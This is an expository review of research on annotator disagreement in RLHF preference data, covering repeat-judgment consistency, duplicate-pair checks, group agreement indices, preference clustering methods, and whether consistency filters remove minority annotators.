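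## Separating noise from lasting disagreement by tracking annotators

Preference datasets seldom contain repeat judgments by the same annotator, so direct evidence about how stable people's choices are is thin.

### Repeat judgments after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study from October, examined whether people like it when a chatbot uses saved information about them. Participants compared two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT. A language model wrote both answers, one with access to notes about the participant and one without. Participants could rate one answer as much better or slightly better, or the two as about the same.

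Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of their pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First judgment | Preferred the same answer again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Both | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

In other studies, two different people typically agree on 60% to 80% of pairs, which is about as often as these participants agreed with themselves. If both rates came from the same pairs, hardly any of the disagreement would be lasting. But this study has no rate of agreement between people, because each participant judged answers to their own questions, based on their own memories, and nobody else judged those pairs.

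Not all of the 32% who didn't repeat their choice reversed it, because answering "about the same" the second time also counted as disagreement. If they had all reversed it, the flip rate on each occasion would be 20%, since 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The real rate is probably somewhat lower.

The sample is also small, with 75 comparisons from only ten people. Even if the comparisons are treated as independent, the overall rate has a margin of error of about 11 points. The 15-point difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance, although it is in the expected direction. Because of this difference, the researchers kept only the "much better" judgments for their reward model, which left 291 of the 673 judgments that favored one answer.

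### Inconsistent ratings in two existing datasets

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looks for instability in two datasets that other teams collected. In PRISM, participants scored chatbot replies in their own conversations. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. Both datasets use a 100-point scale.

The researchers looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if its two ratings differed by at least 15 points. This was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 pairs in PluriHarms (36%).

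Both counts include ratings that could reasonably differ. In PRISM, the person scored the same reply in only 65 of the 136 cases and different text in the rest. In PluriHarms, 392 of the 673 comparisons involved prompts that the researchers considered unequally harmful. On the three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent, about 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. Two prompts asked for ways to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems, and one person rated the first 100 and the second 0. The average annotator also rated the first higher, by 15 points, so its wording may have suggested a greater danger.

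The clearest evidence is 44 cases in which one person gave markedly different scores to the same reply, from the same model, to the same prompt. One participant scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44 reflected no preference, and that in 14 others the person had formed a preference on the spot. But all 44 come from pairs they had already found to be inconsistent, so the cases can't show how often people repeat a score.

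An annotator's scores can also change while their preference stays the same. Suppose someone scores the long answer about boiling an egg at 80 and the short one at 60, then returns a week later in a stricter mood and gives them 60 and 40. Both scores fell by 20 points, but the person preferred the long answer both times.

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested what inconsistent annotators do to a majority vote on harm. For this they used a different measure, based on themes such as privacy or self-harm:

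inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / average variance of random sets of that person's ratings

The random sets contain as many prompts as the theme does. A ratio near 1 means a person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across all prompts. People below the median ratio rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than people above it. The researchers report that removing the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

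Their more detailed results come from repeatedly drawing five annotators at random. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. If the 18.6% combines both counts, removing the inconsistent half accounts for only about 11 percentage points of it.

This measure uses no repeat judgments, and it can penalize careful reading. Suppose one privacy prompt is about checking one's own credit record and another is about finding a stranger's home address. An annotator who rates them 5 and 90 adds a lot of variance within the theme, while one who rates every privacy prompt 80 looks perfectly consistent.

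### Duplicated pairs as a check on annotators

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose slipping duplicate pairs into each annotator's ordinary work. In their model, an annotator judges a share η of pairs carefully and labels the rest by flipping a coin. Even a careful annotator gives a different label the second time with probability δ/2. The annotator's rate of agreement with their own earlier labels is then

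1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

If η is 0.9 and δ is 0.1, this comes to 90.5%. Someone who labels everything at random would agree with themselves 50% of the time.

The usual alternative is to have an expert label some of the same pairs, which works poorly when people have different tastes. Suppose annotators and experts both choose the long answer 70% of the time. A fully careful annotator matches the expert on only 58% of pairs, and one who is careful on 80% of pairs matches on 56.4%. Telling these two annotators apart with a 5% chance of each kind of mistake would take about 10,000 expert checks. With duplicates and a δ of 0.1, they would agree with themselves 95% and 86% of the time, so about 110 duplicates would be enough.

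That example favors duplicates because every pair in it is contested. Experts do better when most pairs have a clear winner, as Liu, Wang and colleagues found for one of four datasets. For the other three, they calculated that even an ideal expert would need 100 to 500 checks per annotator.

Duplicates also help minorities because each annotator's labels are compared only with their own. An annotator who consistently prefers short answers passes as easily as anyone else, while an expert who likes detail would mark many of the same labels as mistakes.

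However, the formula contains only the product η(1 − δ), so the agreement rate can't separate carelessness from weak preferences. Ignoring ties, the 68% agreement in the memory study implies a product of 0.36. The participants might have read only 36% of the pairs carefully and had stable preferences about all of those, or they might have read every pair carefully and still changed their answer on 32% of them. The developer would want to replace the annotators in the first case and record more ties in the second.

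The model also assumes that careless annotators choose at random, but an annotator who always picks the longer response without reading it would agree with themselves every time. Liu, Wang and colleagues design bonus payments based on the check's results, and an annotator could earn one by following any simple rule.

Repeating items adds little to the cost of annotation. Ghafouri and colleagues give an example in which five annotators each label 2,000 items at 50 cents per label, and repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to the $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator.

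### Dividing disagreement into two parts

Repeated labels are more informative when other people also label the same pairs. Suppose one annotator labels each of 1,000 pairs twice, a week apart, and a second annotator labels each pair once. The two annotators disagree on 300 pairs, and the first annotator's two labels differ on 200.

As in the earlier calculation, the gap between the two rates measures lasting disagreement. Here the gap is 100 pairs, a third of the 300 disagreements, and inconsistency accounts for the other 200. A sample this size has a margin of error of three to four points, so the lasting share could be from about a fifth to nearly half.

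Very different populations can produce these two rates:

- In one, 9% of people prefer the other response on every pair, and 11% of labels flip.
- In another, everyone has the same preference on two-thirds of the pairs, people split evenly and firmly on the remaining third, and 11% of labels flip.

In the population with 9% dissenters, about 18% of labels go against the majority. If the first reward model has learned the majority's ranking, all of these labels would fall in its error set, but only 44% of them would be dissenters' sincere choices. Error-based reweighting would therefore give most of the extra weight to slips. In the population that splits evenly on a third of the pairs, about 61% of the error set would be sincere choices, but the people who made them would not be a minority.

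Several things can distort the estimate:

Annotators who remember their first labels may repeat them, hiding some self-disagreement. If they repeated a quarter of their first labels from memory, the measured self-disagreement rate of 20% would be three-quarters of the true rate, 26.7%. Only a ninth of the disagreement would then be lasting. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend placing at least 20 other items between the two judgments, and waiting one to two weeks for research datasets.

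An annotator who grows tired of long answers between sessions counts as inconsistent, even though both labels were sincere. If such changed views caused 5 of the 20 points of self-disagreement, noise would explain only half of the disagreement between people. The other half would reflect preferences people held when they answered.

Annotators may consistently misread the instructions. When asked for the more helpful response, for example, one may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out. The estimate includes this misreading as a lasting difference in preference, though interviews with annotators might reveal it.

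### Agreement within and across groups

Even if a large share of the disagreement is lasting, that doesn't show that the same annotators dissent together across many pairs. To find a group, researchers have to check whether its members agree with each other more than with outsiders.

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, turn this comparison into a number:

group association index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

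An index of 1 means that members agree with outsiders as much as with each other. One of the agreement measures used is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. A matching measure covers agreement across groups.

Suppose half of the annotators like short answers and the other half like long ones, but their tastes conflict on a quarter of the pairs. Everyone's labels flip 10% of the time. Two people with the same taste then disagree on 18% of pairs, and two with different tastes disagree on 34%. Corrected for the 50% disagreement expected by chance, agreement is 1 − 0.18/0.50 = 0.64 within each group and 1 − 0.34/0.50 = 0.32 between them. The index is the ratio of the two, which is 2 for both groups. With a flip rate of 30%, agreement falls to 0.16 and 0.08, but the index is still 2 because noise that affects everyone equally cancels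 out of the ratio.

Unequal noise can make a group look as if it has distinctive tastes. Suppose everyone has the same tastes, but one group's labels flip 10% of the time and the other's flip 30% of the time. Agreement is 0.64 within the careful group, 0.16 within the careless group and 0.32 between them. Dividing the agreement within each group by the agreement between them gives an index of 2 for the careful group and 0.5 for the careless group. A researcher who reported only the careful group's index would mistake carefulness for a shared perspective, so it's important to look at both.

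Prabhakaran and colleagues test whether an index could be due to chance by shuffling the demographic profiles among the annotators many times and recalculating agreement after each shuffle. If few of the random groups produce a value as extreme as the real group's, the association is statistically significant. This avoids treating the many labels from each annotator as independent observations. But the test can't show whether a group stands out because of its tastes or its carefulness.

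They applied the method to two datasets. One comes from *DICES Dataset* (2023), which collected safety ratings of chatbot conversations and recorded each rater's age, gender and race. The version they used has 350 conversations, each rated by the same 104 people. In the other, D3, about 4,300 people from different cultural regions rated how offensive social media posts are, with about 24 ratings per post. Prabhakaran and colleagues found that raters in these data disagreed systematically along demographic lines.

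Which groups differ in their ratings depends on the task and on how researchers divide people. Prabhakaran and colleagues cite an earlier study of safety ratings that found little difference between racial groups or between men and women, but found differences when it combined race and gender. In sentiment analysis, another study found differences by race but not by gender.

These results show that some disagreement about safety and offensiveness is shared and not just individual inconsistency. They don't show how much of the disagreement in a preference dataset is shared, because neither dataset contains preference pairs. Group differences are also much easier to detect when 104 people judge every item than with MultiPref's four annotators per pair.

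### Sorting annotators by their choices

People who like short answers don't necessarily share an age or nationality. A developer who knows which labels came from the same person can look for groups with shared preferences in the labels themselves.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, do this with expectation-maximization, a method that alternates between guessing who belongs to which group and updating a model of each group:

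1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. For each annotator, multiply together the probabilities that a reward model gives to all of that person's labels. Assign the person to the model with the highest product.
3. Retrain each reward model on the labels of the people assigned to it.
4. Repeat the assignment and retraining until the groups stop changing.

Suppose one model gives the short answer a probability of 0.7 on every pair, and the other gives it 0.3. If an annotator chooses the short answer once, that choice is 2.3 times as likely under the first model as under the second. After four short choices and one long one, the ratio is about 13, and after 16 short and 4 long it is about 26,000. One accidental click therefore has little effect once an annotator has labeled enough pairs. The developer can't combine anonymous labels this way, because they don't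 know which ones came from the same annotator.

After identifying the groups, MaxMin-RLHF trains a language model to raise the reward of whichever group is currently worst off. This gives minority groups influence without upweighting individual errors.

Chakraborty and colleagues first showed why a minority might need this. They had GPT-4 play two kinds of user with different preferences and trained a single reward model on the combined labels. With equal numbers of each, the model's accuracy was 66.8% for the first kind and 70.4% for the second. When the first kind outnumbered the second ten to one, accuracy rose to 71.6% for the majority and fell to 42.0% for the minority.

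They then tested the grouping method on 60 simulated users, split evenly between two kinds. It sorted all of them correctly after four rounds. The resulting language model beat its starting point in 57.5% of comparisons according to one group's preferences and 60.0% according to the other's. A model trained with a single reward model on an even mixture scored 56.0% and 52.0%. With 50 test prompts, each rate has a margin of error of about 14 points.

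The perfect sorting is weak evidence that the method would find groups among real annotators. Chakraborty and colleagues created exactly two kinds of user and told the algorithm to find two groups. Users of the same kind all followed the same instructions, and no user had a mix of the two kinds' preferences. A real annotator may prefer short recipes but long explanations of tax law, and nobody knows how many groups real annotators form, if any.

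The algorithm also returns as many groups as the developer asks for, even if everyone has the same tastes. It might separate careful annotators from careless ones, because careful annotators' labels fit a reward model with larger score differences. A convincing test on real data would check whether the groups predict labels left out of the fitting, and whether the same annotators end up together when the algorithm runs on a different half of their labels.

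The number of labels per person also limits what any such method can do. Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025) prove in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* that the error in estimating one user's preferences comes from random noise and bias. Using only that person's labels leaves a lot of noise. Adding labels from similar people reduces the noise but introduces bias if their preferences differ. A loose definition of "similar" would group a small minority with the majority, while a strict one would leave too little data to estimate its members' preferences.

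They also show that well-chosen new comparisons can help more than random ones. For example, if an annotator has mostly judged pairs that differ in accuracy, the developer learns more about their length preferences by showing them two equally accurate answers of different lengths.

### Models without annotator records, and results on real users

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, try to find different preferences without knowing who gave each label. They train several reward models together, along with a small network called a router that decides how much each one should count for a given prompt. The probability of a label is

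Σ (router's weight on model k) × sigmoid(r_k,chosen − r_k,rejected)

Suppose one model favors short answers and gives the short answer about eggs a probability of 0.8, while another gives it 0.2. If the router puts 30% of the weight on the first model and 70% on the second, the overall probability is 0.38. A single reward model could give the same probability, and the earlier proof about opposing groups extends this ambiguity to whole datasets.

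For MiCRo's main tests, Shen and colleagues took datasets that rate each response on qualities such as correctness and verbosity, and made a separate preference label for each quality rather than for each group of people. They left out of the training data any pair on which all the qualities agreed. A second stage then trained the router on 50 examples per quality, each with a statement of what the user wanted.

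| Training data | Test data | Single reward model | MiCRo |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2 | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| RPR | RPR | 65.9% | 82.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | RPR | 77.5% | 81.3% |
| A collection of about 700,000 ordinary pairs | RPR | 80.0% | 81.1% |

The gain was largest when the training data came from RPR, where the researchers had built in conflicts between qualities, and was only about one point when it came from the large general collection. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their settings are partly artificial. The method may still be useful for responding to stated wishes, since someone who asks for a short answer can get one without the developer knowing whether any of the original annotators liked brevity. But it doesn't help a developer decide which labels in an error set came from annotators who did.

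In November 2026, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested for personal preferences in real data. Their method needs to know which user gave each label. It splits the reward for each user into a part that everyone shares and a part for that user alone:

reward for user u = e · V(w + d_u)

Here e is a vector representing the response, V is a set of possible reward directions, w holds the weights all users share, and d_u is user u's departure from those weights. Setting every d_u to zero and testing the model again shows how much these departures contribute.

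On Community Alignment, a dataset of real people's choices, removing the personal parts changed accuracy on new pairs by less than a tenth of a percentage point, well within the noise. Users in this test had a median of 225 pairs each, and looking only at users with at least 250 made no difference. Fitting a personal part for new users from five pairs each lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. The personal parts also had no reliable benefit on PRISM, which has about a tenth as much data per user.

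A result like this could mean that the method misses personal preferences that exist. To check, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial users with known and often opposite tastes. A single shared direction predicted 52% of their choices, and each user's own direction predicted 91%. They also planted two opposing groups in the PRISM data, which raised accuracy from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore find strong differences like the planted ones with as much data as PRISM provides.

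Real differences in taste may be weaker or take a different form. The descriptions of the responses came from a single existing reward model, which may not capture what people disagree about. A firm opinion about one joke wouldn't help predict the same person's other choices. The result is evidence against large, general differences in taste that this reward model can represent, but it doesn't show that all disagreement is noise.

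Eldagla and colleagues also found an error behind some of the earlier evidence for personalization. The released code for a method called LoRe formatted the chosen responses as plain text but left brackets and quotation marks around the rejected ones, so a model could identify the chosen response from the punctuation alone. Correcting this lowered accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model that LoRe started from.

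| Method | Records it needs | Whose preferences the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | Annotator identities and several labels from each | Two kinds of simulated user | Sorted everyone correctly |
| MiCRo | No identities, but some examples with stated wishes | Qualities such as verbosity | Gains of 1 to 16 points over a single reward model |
| Reward Basis Decomposition | Annotator identities and many labels from each | Real users in two datasets | No reliable gain from the personal parts |

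A developer who knows which annotator made each choice could also run a simpler test for one suspected taste. On Community Alignment, the longer response won only about 51% of the time. People may not care about length, or opposing tastes may cancel out. Counting how often each person chose the longer response would help tell these apart. Someone who judged 225 pairs and doesn't care about length should choose the longer response about 43% to 57% of the time, so a person who chose it only 30% of the time would stand out.

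### Whether a consistency filter removes a minority

Once developers can measure how consistent each annotator is, they may want to drop the least consistent ones. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest excluding annotators below a consistency threshold or giving their labels less weight. This could remove the people the developers were trying to protect.

The PluriHarms results give some reason for concern because the less consistent half of annotators rated prompts as less harmful, so removing them makes the majority's standard stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the difference as a bias in unstable judgments. But the people they removed may also have had a more permissive view of harm, or may have judged each prompt by its details instead of its theme.

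Carelessness could also explain part of the difference. Random ratings on a 100-point scale average about 50, so careless annotators look permissive when careful annotators give higher ratings. Prompts that the consistent annotators consider harmless could help separate these explanations, because careless annotators would tend to rate them as more harmful than the consistent annotators do, while permissive annotators would rate them about the same or lower.

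Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits explained very little of the variation in consistency. This is evidence that the filter doesn't disproportionately remove a large demographic group. However, their model included only 97 people, too few to support strong conclusions about small groups. The result also doesn't rule out that the filter removes a minority whose members share a taste but no demographic trait.

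A filter that drops inconsistent annotators can remove a minority because its members have weaker preferences. Suppose most people choose the long answer 90% of the time and a minority chooses the short one 65% of the time. Members of the majority contradict themselves on 18% of repeated pairs, and members of the minority do so on 45.5%. A rule that drops anyone above 40% would remove nearly the whole minority if each person labeled enough repeated pairs. The remaining labels would be more consistent and would show almost no sign that anyone preferred short answers.

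The minority's preference is still measurable. Over 100 similar pairs, a person who chooses the short answer 65% of the time would usually choose it between 56 and 74 times, which is distinguishable from guessing. Before dropping inconsistent annotators, a developer can check whether they favor one kind of answer across many pairs. If they do, collecting more labels from them would reduce the noise without discarding their preferences.
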